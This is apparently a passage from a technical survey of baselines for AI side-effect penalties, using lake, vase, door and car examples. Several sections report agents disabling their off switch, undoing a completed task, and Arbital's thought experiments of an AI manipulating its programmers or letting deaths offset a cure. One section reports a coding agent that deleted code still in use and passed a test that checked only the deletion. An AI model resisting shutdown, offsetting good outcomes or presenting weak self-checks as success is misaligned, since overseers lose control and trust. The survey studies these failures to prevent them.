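The two measures that reliably left the vase safe count only irreversible losses. An agent that has taken the vase off the belt can still put it back, so it can reach every state that it could have reached otherwise. The rescue therefore incurs no penalty to offset. Discounting adds a small penalty, because putting the vase back takes a few steps, which makes some states slightly harder to reach. The agent has nothing else left to gain, so even this small penalty can lead it to put the vase back. Measures that count gains penalize the rescue directly, since an intact vase opens up possibilities that a broken one does not. According to Krakovna and colleagues, attainable utility probably achieved its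 partial success only because learning was incomplete.

No measure passed all three tests with this reference. Counting only irreversible losses also means ignoring any damage that someone could later repair, even if the repair would be difficult. Relative reachability, the more discriminating of the two measures that left the vase safe, led the agent to disable the off switch. The measure counts only losses, and staying switched on was a gain because doing nothing would have ended the episode early.

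Turner and colleagues repeated the vase test with seven agents. Only the two that used the inaction reference put the vase back on the belt. Both planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model of the environment, so errors in the model cannot explain their behavior.

Arbital gives a more drastic example, in which an AI cures cancer and then acts to keep the world's annual number of deaths where it would have been without the cure. In another of its examples, an AI alters its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing. These are thought experiments about very capable systems, but the incentive is the same as in the example of the vase on the conveyor belt. People respond to what an agent does, and those responses don't occur in the world where it never acted. Using that world as the reference removes the agent's reason to interfere with what people would have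 done anyway, but can give it a reason to suppress their reactions to its own work.

### Cleaning up after a task or undoing it

Drawing water from the lake is only a means of growing crops, whereas keeping the vase intact is the goal of the task. Lindner and colleagues generalize this distinction. They consider offsetting desirable when it reverses something the agent did on the way to its goal, and undesirable when it reverses a consequence of reaching the goal.

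This distinction led Krakovna and colleagues to change their recommendation. In 2019 they favoured the stepwise inaction reference, which gives the agent no reason to offset anything. In 2020 they recommended the inaction reference, because an agent should sometimes undo its own effects, for instance by closing a door it opened on its way out. The question remains open, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise version, partly to avoid penalizing a single action many times.

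Current software agents offset too little of their own effects when nothing in their instructions or incentives calls for it. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent software and language model on 12 computer infrastructure tasks, such as recovering a crashed system, with three attempts at each. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the repair worked but only 38.9% of those on whether they had cleaned up, and all 18 combinations left things behind. The two kinds of check came from different tasks, so the gap does not measure a drop within the same tasks.

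*RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents can find and delete obsolete code that is making a program fail. When the instructions no longer asked for a clean-up, the share of obsolete lines that three models deleted fell by 28 to 37 percentage points. The agents had not written that code themselves, so this was not strictly offsetting. But it suggests that a designer who wants an agent to tidy up needs to give it a reason to. An inaction reference does this automatically for everything the agent has changed.

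### Rewarding every state in which the task stays done

Krakovna and colleagues propose to keep the inaction reference and change the task reward. On the vase belt, the agent would earn 1 point for every step the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for lifting it off. They argue that specifying what an agent should do includes specifying which effects belong to the task, though no designer can be expected to list everything it should not do.

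Suppose the reward is $\rho$ per step and the intact vase is a deviation of size $\delta$. Putting the vase back saves the agent $\lambda\delta$ at each remaining step and loses it $\rho$. The agent leaves the vase alone if

$$\rho > \lambda\delta.$$

No one-time reward is large enough to stop the agent from putting the vase back, because the agent has already collected it by the time it decides. The new reward works only if the designer sets it high enough for the chosen weight and measure. Krakovna and colleagues did not test the new reward in their experiments.

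Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. One is that a state where the task is done can still contain a harmful side effect, and a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent ignore the harm. Suppose the only safe place for the rescued vase blocks a fire exit, which adds a deviation of size $\eta$. The designer needs $\rho > \lambda\delta$ to keep the vase off the belt, but if $\rho$ is also above $\lambda(\delta + \eta)$, the agent will leave the exit blocked. The objection is weaker when the agent could easily put the vase somewhere harmless, because the penalty is still lower there.

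Another objection is that many tasks have no finished state to reward. The farm agent's crop output builds up day by day, and there is no particular day when the growing is done. The repair gives a designer little guidance for tasks like this.

The last objection is that rewarding an agent at every step after it finishes its task gives it a reason to stay switched on. With a single reward, it would have nothing more to earn. This is a serious drawback for a safety measure, especially since three of the five measures that counted only losses led the agent to disable the off switch even without the repeated rewards.

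Another difficulty is that, as Lindner and colleagues remark in passing, nobody can assign a reward to every consequence of a task unless the task is simple. A designer could reward the AI in Arbital's example for every day its patients remain free of cancer. The AI would then have a reason to protect the cure, but fewer people would still die than in the reference world, and the AI could make up the difference by letting other people die. The reward protects only the consequences it covers, so the designer again has to work out which attributes matter, which the instruction to keep everything else the same was supposed to make unnecessary.

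Another possible fix is to still give the reward only once, but recompute the reference state from the current state whenever the agent earns a reward, so that the rescued vase becomes part of the default. This is a form of reset, which raises the question of when to reset.

### Protecting the consequences of the goal

Lindner and colleagues suggest using cause and effect to tell wanted offsetting from unwanted offsetting. Their proposal needs a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from each cause to its direct effects. The designer finds the goal in the graph and follows the arrows leading out of it. The agent must not interfere with the states they lead to, but it may offset its effects on everything else.

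Suppose the farm agent's goal is to have the field watered by day 10. Watering the field causes the harvest, so the agent must not spoil the harvest to return to the reference state. Drawing water from the lake both waters the field and lowers the lake, but the watered field does not cause the lake to be low, so the agent may refill the lake. In the vase example, the goal is to get the vase off the belt. Achieving it causes the vase to survive, so the agent must not put the vase back.

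The proposal does not need a reward that continues after the task is done, so it avoids the shutdown problem. But someone has to supply an accurate causal graph, and the method covers only tasks with a definite goal state. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to handle tasks with continuing rewards, such as growing as much as possible. They suggest using causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that also show an agent's decisions and rewards.

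A deeper difficulty is that some consequences of achieving a goal are unwanted. An example on Arbital is an AI asked to paint all cars pink. People will notice that their cars are pink, and the AI should not prevent that. But if the paint consists of tiny machines that copy themselves, their spread also follows from the cars being painted, so an exemption for everything that follows from the goal would cover it. Under Lindner and colleagues' rule as stated, the agent might even have to leave the machines alone.

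Arbital considers exempting only typical consequences from what the AI must minimize. Most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice, and few lead to self-copying machines. Its counterexample is shutting down a nuclear power plant, where the AI should release as little radioactivity as possible, not the typical amount. If no neutral test can separate welcome consequences from unwelcome ones, the article suggests that people could approve a short list of expected consequences and have the AI minimize the rest, or have the AI report its largest effects to them before it acts.

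*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) later used causal graphs for a related purpose. It limits which causal routes count when an agent pursues its objective, so that the agent has no incentive to use a delicate part of the world as a means to an end. The agent may still change that part as a side effect. At the lake, such an objective could remove the incentive to lower the water in order to influence the neighbour, but it would not by itself tell the agent to put back the water it drew for the crops.

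### Changes that other people have come to rely on

Offsetting that would have been welcome at first can become harmful later, because other people may have made decisions based on the change. Naiff and Goel point out that under the inaction reference an agent should reverse its past effects as far as possible, regardless of the harm the reversal may do. The agent could have caused those effects before anyone gave it a penalty, or because a large reward outweighed the penalty.

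Suppose the farm agent never repaid its 12 units, so on day 20 the lake is at 48 and the reference is 60. By then the neighbour has built a dock to suit the lower shoreline, and raising the water by 12 units would flood it. The reference does not include the dock, because the neighbour would not have built it there if the agent had never acted. If the measure covers the dock as well as the water, raising the lake and flooding the dock reduces the deviation in both.

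A deviation measure could in principle account for people's plans, but an agent would first have to find out who relies on what. Results from software suggest that this is hard even when the dependencies are written down. Yuan and colleagues created their tasks by putting deleted code back into newer versions of 34 programs, so that removing it would restore each program exactly. All seven models broke working functions, in 115 of 1,400 runs in total. In one case, the agent deleted a method that the current program still used, then ran its own test, which passed because it checked only that the method was gone.

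Naiff and Goel suggest that some incentive to offset recent effects may be worth having, and that the main danger is reversing old ones. They describe a compromise in which the agent plans over a limited window and compares its plan with doing nothing from the start of that window. With a window of a few days, the farm agent would have a reason to return water it had just drawn, but on day 20 it would have no reason to flood the neighbour's dock.

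## Comparing with doing nothing for one step

In Naiff and Goel's compromise, the agent compares its plan with doing nothing over a window of a few days. Shortening the window to one step gives the stepwise inaction reference, $b_t = T_\varnothing(s_{t-1})$, in which a no-op replaces only the agent's last action.

With the stepwise reference, if the agent takes the no-op, the actual and reference states are identical and the deviation is zero. This holds from every state, including one in which the agent has just rescued a vase or drawn 12 units of water. With the inaction reference, it is guaranteed only if the agent has never departed from the default policy. The stepwise penalty therefore gives the agent no reason to stop changes it did not cause or to reverse those it did.

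### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues introduced this reference in their 2019 paper as part of attainable utility preservation, a method that penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals. An earlier blog post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, illustrates the comparison with a plan to open a door, cross a room and sit down. It judges each action separately, with the agent waiting for the rest of the time:

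| Action judged | Plan with the action | Plan without it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the door | open, wait, wait | wait, wait, wait |
| Crossing the room | open, cross, wait | open, wait, wait |
| Sitting down | open, cross, sit | open, cross, wait |

The total penalty is a sum of absolute values, one for each action, so no later action can reduce it. The post gives this as the reason for judging actions one at a time.

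In the 2019 paper, the designer supplies $N$ auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most discounted reward the agent could expect on goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued only that goal. The penalty compares this with the value after a no-op, and a scaling term makes the result independent of the units of reward:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

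Suppose three auxiliary goals are worth 10, 8 and 2 after a no-op, and 10, 5 and 4 after some other action. The absolute differences are 0, 3 and 2, the scaling term is 20, and the penalty is $5\lambda/20 = \lambda/4$. The third goal adds to the penalty even though the action made it easier to achieve. Turner and colleagues count gains so that the agent is also penalized for disabling an off switch, since doing so makes almost any goal easier to pursue.

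The auxiliary goals do not have to include anything the designer wants. The experiments usually used 30 random goals, and five were enough in one test. Turner and colleagues take this as a sign that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. For instance, breaking a factory's equipment makes many goals harder to achieve.

### Charging each change once

In the conveyor belt example, the inaction reference penalized the agent at every step after it rescued the vase, because the vase was still intact. With the stepwise reference, the agent is penalized only at the step when it lifts the vase off the belt and collects its reward. One step later, the reference state also has the vase off the belt, so the agent gets no penalty for doing nothing. Putting the vase back would be a new change and would be penalized too.

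Krakovna and colleagues tested this in 2019 with the eight versions of their deviation measures. With the stepwise reference, all eight left the vase safe and came close to the best possible score on the sushi belt. Only two reliably left the vase safe with the inaction reference. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1 on the vase task, so the vase result shows only that the penalty introduced no new fault. The box environment does test protection against side effects. Relative reachability and attainable utility passed it with the stepwise reference, while plain unreachability failed it with every reference.

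Turner and colleagues' comparison of seven agents better isolates the effect of the reference state. Only their full method passed all five tests, which involved a crate, a pacing person, an off switch, the vase and the pallet. When they changed only the reference state, the version using inaction failed just the vase test, and the version using the starting state failed the pallet and off-switch tests.

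The inaction reference penalizes the agent for a unit missing from the lake every day until the agent replaces it, while the stepwise reference applies a penalty of $\lambda$ only once. Under the stepwise reference, the agent therefore draws water whenever a unit is worth more than $\lambda$ to the crops. Importing a unit later to replace it adds another penalty of $\lambda$ if the measure counts changes in both directions. Splitting a large draw into small ones doesn't lower the total penalty, because the penalties on the parts add up to at least the penalty on the whole, as *Towards a New Impact Measure* points out for its own penalty.

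In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied the one-step comparison to SafeLife, whose levels have billions of possible states. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from random exploration, and measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed existing patterns of green cells. In the task with spawners, compared with an agent with no penalty, their agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects. An agent penalized for differences from the starting state usually earned no reward.

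Results were more mixed in the three tasks without spawners. The one-step agent caused about 28%, 63% and 75% of the unpenalized agent's side effects. The agent with the starting-state penalty earned less reward in all three, but caused fewer side effects than the one-step agent in two. That fits the earlier finding that a frozen reference works where little changes by itself. But the two penalties also used different deviation measures, so the reference may not explain the whole difference.

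*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* later extended the comparison from grid worlds to agents built on language models. It replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple safety checks.

### When the two inaction references agree

In some worlds it makes no difference whether the designer rolls the reference forward from the start or from the previous step. Let $y_t$ be the unmentioned attributes at step $t$. Suppose that when the agent does nothing, they follow a fixed rule $h$ that depends only on their own values, so $y_t = h(y_{t-1})$. The inaction reference is then $h$ applied $t$ times to the starting values, or $h^t(y_0)$, and the stepwise reference is $h(y_{t-1})$. Suppose also that the constraint has a tolerance of zero.

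1. At the start, the unmentioned attributes are at $y_0$ under both references.
2. Suppose that the agent has obeyed either constraint up to step $t-1$ and that $y_{t-1} = h^{t-1}(y_0)$.
3. The stepwise constraint now requires $y_t = h(y_{t-1}) = h(h^{t-1}(y_0)) = h^t(y_0)$, which is exactly what the inaction constraint requires.

By induction, the two constraints permit the same behaviour at every step. At the lake, both require the agent to import exactly as much as it draws each day. The argument fails if the constraint has a tolerance, since small permitted changes can then build up. It also fails if the agent has already deviated, or if a named attribute affects an unmentioned one.

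The lake's 12-unit shortfall on day 5 is an example of a past deviation. The level is 78, so on day 6 the stepwise reference is 76, while the inaction reference is 88. An agent that follows the stepwise reference imports only enough to replace what it draws from then on, and the lake ends the month at 28 instead of 40. If an exact constraint counts changes in both directions, it forbids the agent from replacing the missing 12 units, because that would put the lake at 88 against a reference of 76. If the measure counts only shortfalls, the agent may replace them but gains nothing by doing so.

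The stepwise reference starts from the lake's current state, so anyone who wanted the water back does not get it, but the neighbour's dock is not damaged.

### Lowering the lake without drawing from it

Suppose the agent has never drawn any water. On day 0 it plants more land, and the extra crops take up groundwater that would otherwise have fed the lake. From day 1 the lake falls by 2.5 a day instead of 2. Planted land is part of the crop, which the objective names, so the constraint does not cover it. The rule $h$ for the lake now depends on a named attribute as well as the lake's own level, and step 3 of the proof fails.

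The lake stands at 98 on day 1 and then falls by 2.5 on each of the remaining 29 days:

$$98 - 29 \times 2.5 = 25.5.$$

The deviation from the stepwise reference is always zero. On day 0 the level falls by 2 whether or not the agent plants. On every later day the land is already planted, so the lake would fall by 2.5 even if the agent did nothing that day. The agent therefore doesn't have to import any water under this reference. Under the inaction reference, the level still falls by only 2 a day and ends at 40, so the agent would have to import 0.5 units a day for 29 days, or 14.5 units in total.

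People who use the lake lose the same 14.5 units whether the agent pumps the water out or plants crops that intercept it. The one-step comparison penalizes the pumping but not the planting, because the effect of planting appears after the only comparison that could have detected it.

### Looking further ahead with inaction rollouts

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) illustrate a delayed effect with an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. Comparing present states doesn't detect this effect, because the vase is already falling before the step in which it breaks, so it breaks in the reference state too. The same is true of a vase placed on a conveyor belt.

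With an inaction rollout from each state, the agent receives the penalty for breaking the vase when it lets go, because the vase breaks in one rollout and stays in the agent's hand in the other.

Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later step. This is easy to compute but misses anything that happens after that step, so Naiff and Goel note that the window has to be long enough. The 2019 paper by Krakovna and colleagues instead combines all future steps. For each source of value $x$, such as being able to reach a particular state, let $V_x(s)$ be its value in state $s$. The rollout value is a weighted average over the whole future:

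$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V_x\big(T_\varnothing^{k}(s)\big).$$

Separating the first term from the rest gives a recursive formula, which holds in deterministic worlds:

$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)V_x(s) + \gamma\, RV_x\big(T_\varnothing(s)\big).$$

The deviation is then a weighted sum of the differences between the reference state and the actual state,

$$d(s_t, b_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(RV_x(b_t) - RV_x(s_t)\big),$$

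where the function $f$ either counts only losses or counts gains as well.

Suppose the falling vase is worth 1 intact and 0 broken, and it breaks three steps after the agent lets go. The rollout value is 0 once the vase is broken, $1-\gamma$ one step before that, $1-\gamma^2$ two steps before and $1-\gamma^3$ at the moment of release. The vase in the agent's hand has a rollout value of 1, so letting go produces a deviation of $\gamma^3$, or about 0.97 with $\gamma = 0.99$. Comparing values only at the single step two steps ahead would show no deviation, because the vase would still be intact.

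Turner and colleagues' off-switch test shows how much a rollout can matter. The episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables the switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on, and $\gamma$ is 0.996, as in their experiments. An agent that disables the switch immediately can expect $1/(1-\gamma) = 250$. One that waits a step can still disable the switch at the next step, so it can expect 249, and the difference in a one-step comparison is only 1. If the agent keeps waiting during a rollout, it is shut down, which is worth 0, so the difference is 250. Their agent disabled the switch at the default settings when it didn't use rollouts, and left it alone when it did.

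### What a rollout forbids

Rollouts also detect the effect of the planting at the lake. After day 0 the level is 98 with or without the extra crops, but if the agent does nothing from then on, the level on day 30 is 25.5 with them and 40 without. An exact constraint on that difference forbids the planting, even if the agent would have kept the lake at its reference level all month by importing 0.5 units every day, because the rollout contains no imports. The inaction reference would allow the agent to plant as long as it keeps importing.

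The stricter rule guards against plans that are harmless only if the agent completes them. If someone switches the agent off on day 2, nobody will import the missing water, and such a plan becomes harmful. But the rule also excludes useful plans that the agent would have carried out safely.

Replacing the constraint with a penalty would allow the planting but would not lead the agent to make up for it. The table shows the total penalty for three plans. The measure counts both increases and decreases, and the rollout compares the levels on day 30.

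| Plan | Lake on day 30 | Stepwise, no rollout | Stepwise, with rollout | Inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant nothing extra | 40 | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| Plant, import nothing | 25.5 | $0$ | $14.5\lambda$ | $217.5\lambda$ |
| Plant, import 0.5 a day | 40 | $14.5\lambda$ | $29\lambda$ | $0$ |

The inaction reference gives larger figures because it penalizes the growing gap every day, but the order of the plans matters more than the size of the figures. Importing water lets an agent that plants avoid the whole penalty under the inaction reference but increases the penalty under the stepwise one. The rollout adds a penalty of $14.5\lambda$ on the day the agent plants, and each later import is a further deviation because the lake would by then fall by 2.5 a day without it. Counting only shortfalls would remove the penalty on imports, but the agent would still have to pay for the water and would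 gain nothing from it.

### The open door and the red light

The same problem arises in a 2020 example from Krakovna and colleagues. An agent has to go to the store and must open the front door to leave the house. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

Let $p$ be the penalty for the broken vase. The agent receives $p$ when it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the rollout from the open door but not in the rollout from the closed door. Once the agent is outside, the reference for its next action starts with the door open. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so a broken vase is now the default outcome and leaving the door open adds no penalty. Closing the door saves the vase but does not remove the earlier penalty. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, closing the door adds another $p$,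 because an intact vase now deviates from the default.

The inaction reference is a world in which the agent never left the house and the vase is still standing. A broken vase therefore adds a penalty for as long as the episode lasts. Closing the door avoids this penalty, so the agent has a reason to close it if doing so reduces its reward by less than the penalty would.

In a more serious example, a car has to travel along a straight road from A to B. Once it has accelerated, it keeps rolling at a constant speed unless the agent acts. Halfway along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. When the car accelerates, the rollout predicts the collision and the agent receives a penalty $P$. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome.

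If reaching B is worth $\rho$, and stopping at the light costs $e \ge 0$ in delay and any further penalty, the agent has three options:

- staying at A is worth $0$
- driving through the light is worth $\rho - P$
- stopping at the light and then driving on is worth $\rho - P - e$.

Stopping is never better than driving through, whatever the penalty weight. A high weight makes $P$ larger than $\rho$ and keeps the car at A, while a low weight makes it drive through the red light. No weight makes the car set off and then stop, which is the desired behaviour. Under the inaction reference, by contrast, the pedestrian is unharmed in the world where the car never left A, so stopping avoids a penalty that driving through would add.

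### Jumping without a plan to land

Lindner and colleagues trace part of the problem to the assumption that the agent does nothing after its current action. In their example, an agent can jump, but the rollout does not let it plan its landing. The jump is therefore penalized as if the agent stopped moving in midair and fell. The same problem affects any action that is safe only because of a later one, such as accelerating before a red light or planting before importing water.

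They suggest developing other rollout policies, such as one that simulates what the agent would do next under its current policy. At the lake, a rollout that included the planned imports would show no difference on day 30, so the agent could plant without a penalty.

But this alone would not make the agent carry out the imports. The next day, the reference starts again from a lake beside the newly planted land. If the agent still does nothing in the reference rollout, the lake ends at 25.5, and a plan that keeps it at 40 deviates from the reference by 14.5. The agent could avoid that deviation by dropping the imports it had relied on to justify the planting. To hold the agent to its earlier plan, a designer would need to keep a record of what the agent has done and what it still has to do.

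### Delayed effects against offsetting

Resetting the reference at every step removes the agent's earlier actions from the comparison, which is why the agent leaves a rescued vase alone but also leaves the door open. Rescuing the vase and opening the door both change a vase's future, and each change becomes part of the reference one step later. A rollout adds a penalty when the agent causes a delayed effect, but it cannot give the agent a reason to prevent the effect afterwards without also giving it a reason to undo a rescue.

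A designer therefore has to choose between two faults. The inaction reference gives the agent a reason to prevent delayed harm it has set in motion, but may also lead it to undo the results of its task. The stepwise reference gives it no reason to do either. How much this matters depends on whether the task requires an action with a harmful delayed effect. If it doesn't, a rollout can deter the agent from taking such an action, so there is no delayed harm to prevent. If the agent has to open the door, it incurs the penalty for doing so whatever it does next, so the penalty doesn't affect its later actions.

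Delayed effects also led Krakovna and colleagues to switch their recommendation from the stepwise reference in 2019 to the inaction reference in 2020. They used the door example to argue that rollouts miss some of these effects. They based the switch on this argument, not new measurements, since none of the agents in the 2020 experiments used the stepwise reference.

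## Deciding what counts as doing nothing

The inaction reference and the stepwise inaction reference both need a default policy that specifies what the agent does in the imagined history. In the lake example, the no-op is easy to define. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that doing nothing is usually well defined in toy environments but not in the real world, which she named as a possible obstacle to using these measures there. The choice of default matters because the agent is not penalized for harm that would also happen under the default, and it can be penalized for useful work that would not happen under it.

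### A world in which nobody switched the agent on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the actual world with one in which the AI never turned on. To make the second world a real possibility, they imagine that a signal has to pass along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. $X$ is the event that the signal arrives and the AI starts, and $\neg X$ is the event that it does not. They describe the world by a very large number of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of their penalty is the largest change in the probability of any combination $V$ of values:

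$$R = \max_{V}\,\big|P(V \mid X) - P(V \mid \neg X)\big|.$$

The AI can be almost certain to start, because a probability conditional on $\neg X$ does not depend on how likely $\neg X$ is.

The imagined world has to include the people who built the AI, and Armstrong and Levinstein note that they would probably just try again if it failed to start. The comparison would then be between an AI that started today and one that started tomorrow, which could make even a very large impact look small. The designer therefore has to imagine that nobody switched the AI on and nobody tried again, which is less natural than it first appears.

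Under this default, the agent is not penalized for any harm that would have happened without it, even harm it could easily have prevented. It can also be penalized for things people do only because the agent is there.

### An idle agent is still present

Always taking the no-op is a different default from never being switched on because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, the mere presence of an agent can influence its environment. Suppose the farmer used to pump 1 unit of water a day into the lake and stopped when the agent arrived. With an idle agent, the lake falls by 2 a day and stands at 40 on day 30. Without the agent, the farmer would have kept pumping, and the lake would have fallen by only 1 a day, to 70. The idle agent's deviation on day 30 is 0 if the default is the no-op and 30 if the default is never being switched on.

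With the no-op as the default, then, harm that comes from people relying on the agent does not count. With the other default it does, but so does every harmless reaction to the agent. If the farmer takes a holiday because the machine is looking after the crops, the holiday counts as a deviation, and the agent has a reason to prevent it.

Armstrong and Levinstein put the AI in a sealed box so that people cannot see whether it is active. The box is meant to ensure that any visible impact comes from the AI's decisions rather than its existence, not to confine the AI. They also leave out variables that depend directly on the switch, such as the AI's own electricity consumption, though the whole county's consumption could stay in. Neither precaution helps much with a farm manager, since the farmer has to know that it is working.

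Deploying an agent can make the future much worse even if the agent stays idle. In the grid example from Marklund and colleagues, people keep improving the world only if nobody deploys the agent. An agent that always chooses the action "stay" therefore leaves the world in its starting state, which is worth just over half as much as the future without the agent. The farmer who stopped pumping is a milder example of this problem.

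### When doing nothing crashes the car

The meaning of the no-op also depends on what the equipment does when it receives no new command. Suppose the lake pump keeps its last setting, and on day 0 the agent sets it to draw 1 unit a day. If the no-op means sending no command, the default includes every later draw. The stepwise reference without a rollout then gives a total penalty of $\lambda$ for the 30 units drawn over the month. If the no-op means the pump is off, the total penalty for the same water is $30\lambda$.

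Unlike a pump, a moving car has no harmless "off" setting. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where a no-op at any point leads to a crash. The agent is then not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

Let the crash contribute $K$ to the deviation and the spilt coffee $k$, and suppose that the measure simply adds them up. The deviations from the stepwise reference, with a rollout long enough to include the crash, are:

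| Default policy and measure | Driving carefully | Driving carefully but spilling the coffee |
|---|---|---|
| No-op, counting losses | $0$ | $0$ |
| No-op, counting losses and gains | $K + k$ | $K$ |
| Following the road, either measure | $0$ | $k$ |

Counting gains as deviations makes the problem worse. The agent then deviates from the default by staying on the road, and spilling the coffee reduces that deviation by bringing the car's interior closer to its state after a crash.

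The inaction reference avoids this if the car was parked when the agent started, since a parked car stays parked. Lindner and colleagues point out that it fails if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. The no-op from that state leads to a crash, so the reference contains a wrecked car for the rest of the journey, and the agent could scrape a door an hour later without penalty.

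Here the two versions of doing nothing lead to very different outcomes. If nobody had switched the agent on, the human would have kept driving, and the car would usually have arrived with its doors intact. The designer then has to predict how the human would have driven, but the reference state does not include an unexpected crash.

### Following a routine known to be safe

For the winding road, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better default, but they add that such a default is hard to define independently of the task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could write a policy known to be safe, but they warn that this takes time and is not always feasible. In their view, researchers have to solve this problem before they can use impact penalties for continuous control tasks.

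Training might replace some of the expert work. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, which Krakovna published under the name Vika (2020), also contains the red-light example. In the comments, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to serve as the default at each step. The agent would then try to improve on ordinary behaviour without departing far from it. But any bad habits of the trained policy would become part of the reference, so the agent would not be penalised for sharing them.

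People who agree that a default should be safe can still disagree about what a safe driver does. Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?* reports a study by Björn Meder and colleagues, who asked people whether a self-driving car should brake in its lane or swerve when either choice might hit someone. People generally preferred braking in the lane, which suggests that they see it as a reasonable default. A designer who adopts this default excuses the agent for a collision straight ahead but holds it responsible for anyone it hits by swerving.

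The rule for emergencies doesn't specify how fast the car should have been going beforehand. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, an article on judging Waymo's driverless cars, describes two standards that differ on this. One is a hypothetical human who is always attentive and never tired. The other, which the safety researcher Phil Koopman favours, is a "careful and competent" driver who adapts to the context. The careful driver slows down when approaching a school drop-off with double-parked vehicles and children in view, before any child runs into the road.

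Suppose a child runs out so close to the car that even a driver with perfect reactions could not avoid a collision at normal speed. If the default driver is attentive but arrives at normal speed, the collision also happens in the reference state, and the agent is not penalized for it. If the default driver has already slowed down and can stop, the whole injury counts against the agent.

### Fixing the default by contract

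Whoever chooses the default can choose one that makes the agent look good. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) deals with this problem in a proposal for insuring AI agents. Before an agent takes an action with outside consequences, the proposed system charges it a toll that reflects the added risk.

The insurance contract specifies two kinds of doing nothing. The first is a null action, which is used to decide which actions the system has to price. An action needs a price if, compared with the null action, it changes something the contract lists, such as a ledger, a database or a message to a third party, and the agent cannot freely and immediately undo the change. The second is a safe default for each priced action, which keeps the same intent but commits the agent to as little as possible. The safe default for sending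 an email is saving a draft, for executing a trade it is a paper trade with no real money, and for deleting a database table it is logging the proposed change.

The toll for an action $a$ with safe default $a^0$ is

$$c(a) = \rho(L_a) - \rho(L_{a^0}),$$

where $L$ is the eventual loss if the agent takes that action and then follows a fixed policy, and $\rho$ turns an uncertain loss into a single measure of risk. The agent pays the toll if it is positive and receives nothing if it is negative.

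Suppose making a payment has a risk of 100 and drafting it for approval has a risk of 5, so the toll is the difference, 95. If the operator could see this toll and then declare that the alternative was a slightly smaller payment with a risk of 90, the toll would fall to 10. Chen's contract prevents this by fixing the safe default for every action in advance.

Fixing the default early does not make it the right one. An operator could still negotiate a generous default before signing, and Chen does not claim that there is a unique correct toll. The defaults in Chen's examples also add no toll for omissions. If an invoice is due today, saving the payment as a draft makes it late but adds no toll, because saving a draft is the default. Any late fee is already part of $L_{a^0}$. Paying on time may reduce the total risk, but the agent gets no credit for that.

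### Handing the decision to a person

A designer who does not trust any fixed routine can let a person decide. Marklund and colleagues describe a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, for an agent that can delegate to a human at every step. Kosoy measures performance against the expected performance of an agent that always delegates. A designer could also use that policy of always delegating to generate a reference state for side effects.

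If the reference state is what would have happened had the person acted without the agent, the agent isn't penalized for effects the person would have caused anyway. Suppose the farmer would have drawn 1 unit a day. The reference lake then falls by 3 a day and reaches 10 on day 30, so the agent can draw 1 unit a day without penalty. An agent that uses no lake water leaves the level at 40 on day 30. If the measure counts changes in both directions, that agent has a deviation of 30 because it saved water the farmer would have used.

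Delegation differs from never switching the agent on because the person inherits whatever situation the agent has created. This matters most with the stepwise reference, in which the person takes over for only one step. An attentive driver who takes the wheel can keep the car on a winding road, but if the person is a sleeping passenger, the default is again a crash. In Chen's system, the agent may really have to ask a person. When an action's estimated toll exceeds the remaining budget, the system blocks the action, replaces it with the safe default or asks a human for approval.

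### Doing what people expected

Rohin Shah, who led the paper *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, proposed using what people expected the agent to do as another default. He and Krakovna debated this in online comments on a Future of Life Institute podcast (2020), using the example of how other drivers affect a motorist.

Shah pointed out that the stepwise inaction reference compares what the other drivers do with a case in which they all fall unconscious at the wheel. That would cause many accidents and a huge traffic jam, so by this standard the other drivers have an enormous effect on the motorist just by continuing to drive. But the motorist expected them to drive normally. If that expectation is the default, normal driving has almost no effect, while a driver who falls unconscious has a large one.

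Krakovna agreed that the stepwise reference has problems and replied that under the inaction reference, the other driver never left the garage. Shah objected that it is unclear where to start the comparison for a person, whereas a training episode has an obvious starting point. Shah also objected that the roads would always be empty if the other drivers had never set out, so the motorist would count being unable to drive at 120 miles an hour as an effect of other people's driving.

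Krakovna also objected to Shah's default. It still requires modelling a world that did not happen, and it needs a lot of subjective information that may be hard to obtain. People may not even have a settled expectation, since someone surprised by another person's behaviour may also feel that they should have seen it coming. Shah agreed that there was no clear way to turn the idea into code. He had offered it as an account of what people would call impactful, and said he had no strong opinion on which default would best prevent a catastrophe.

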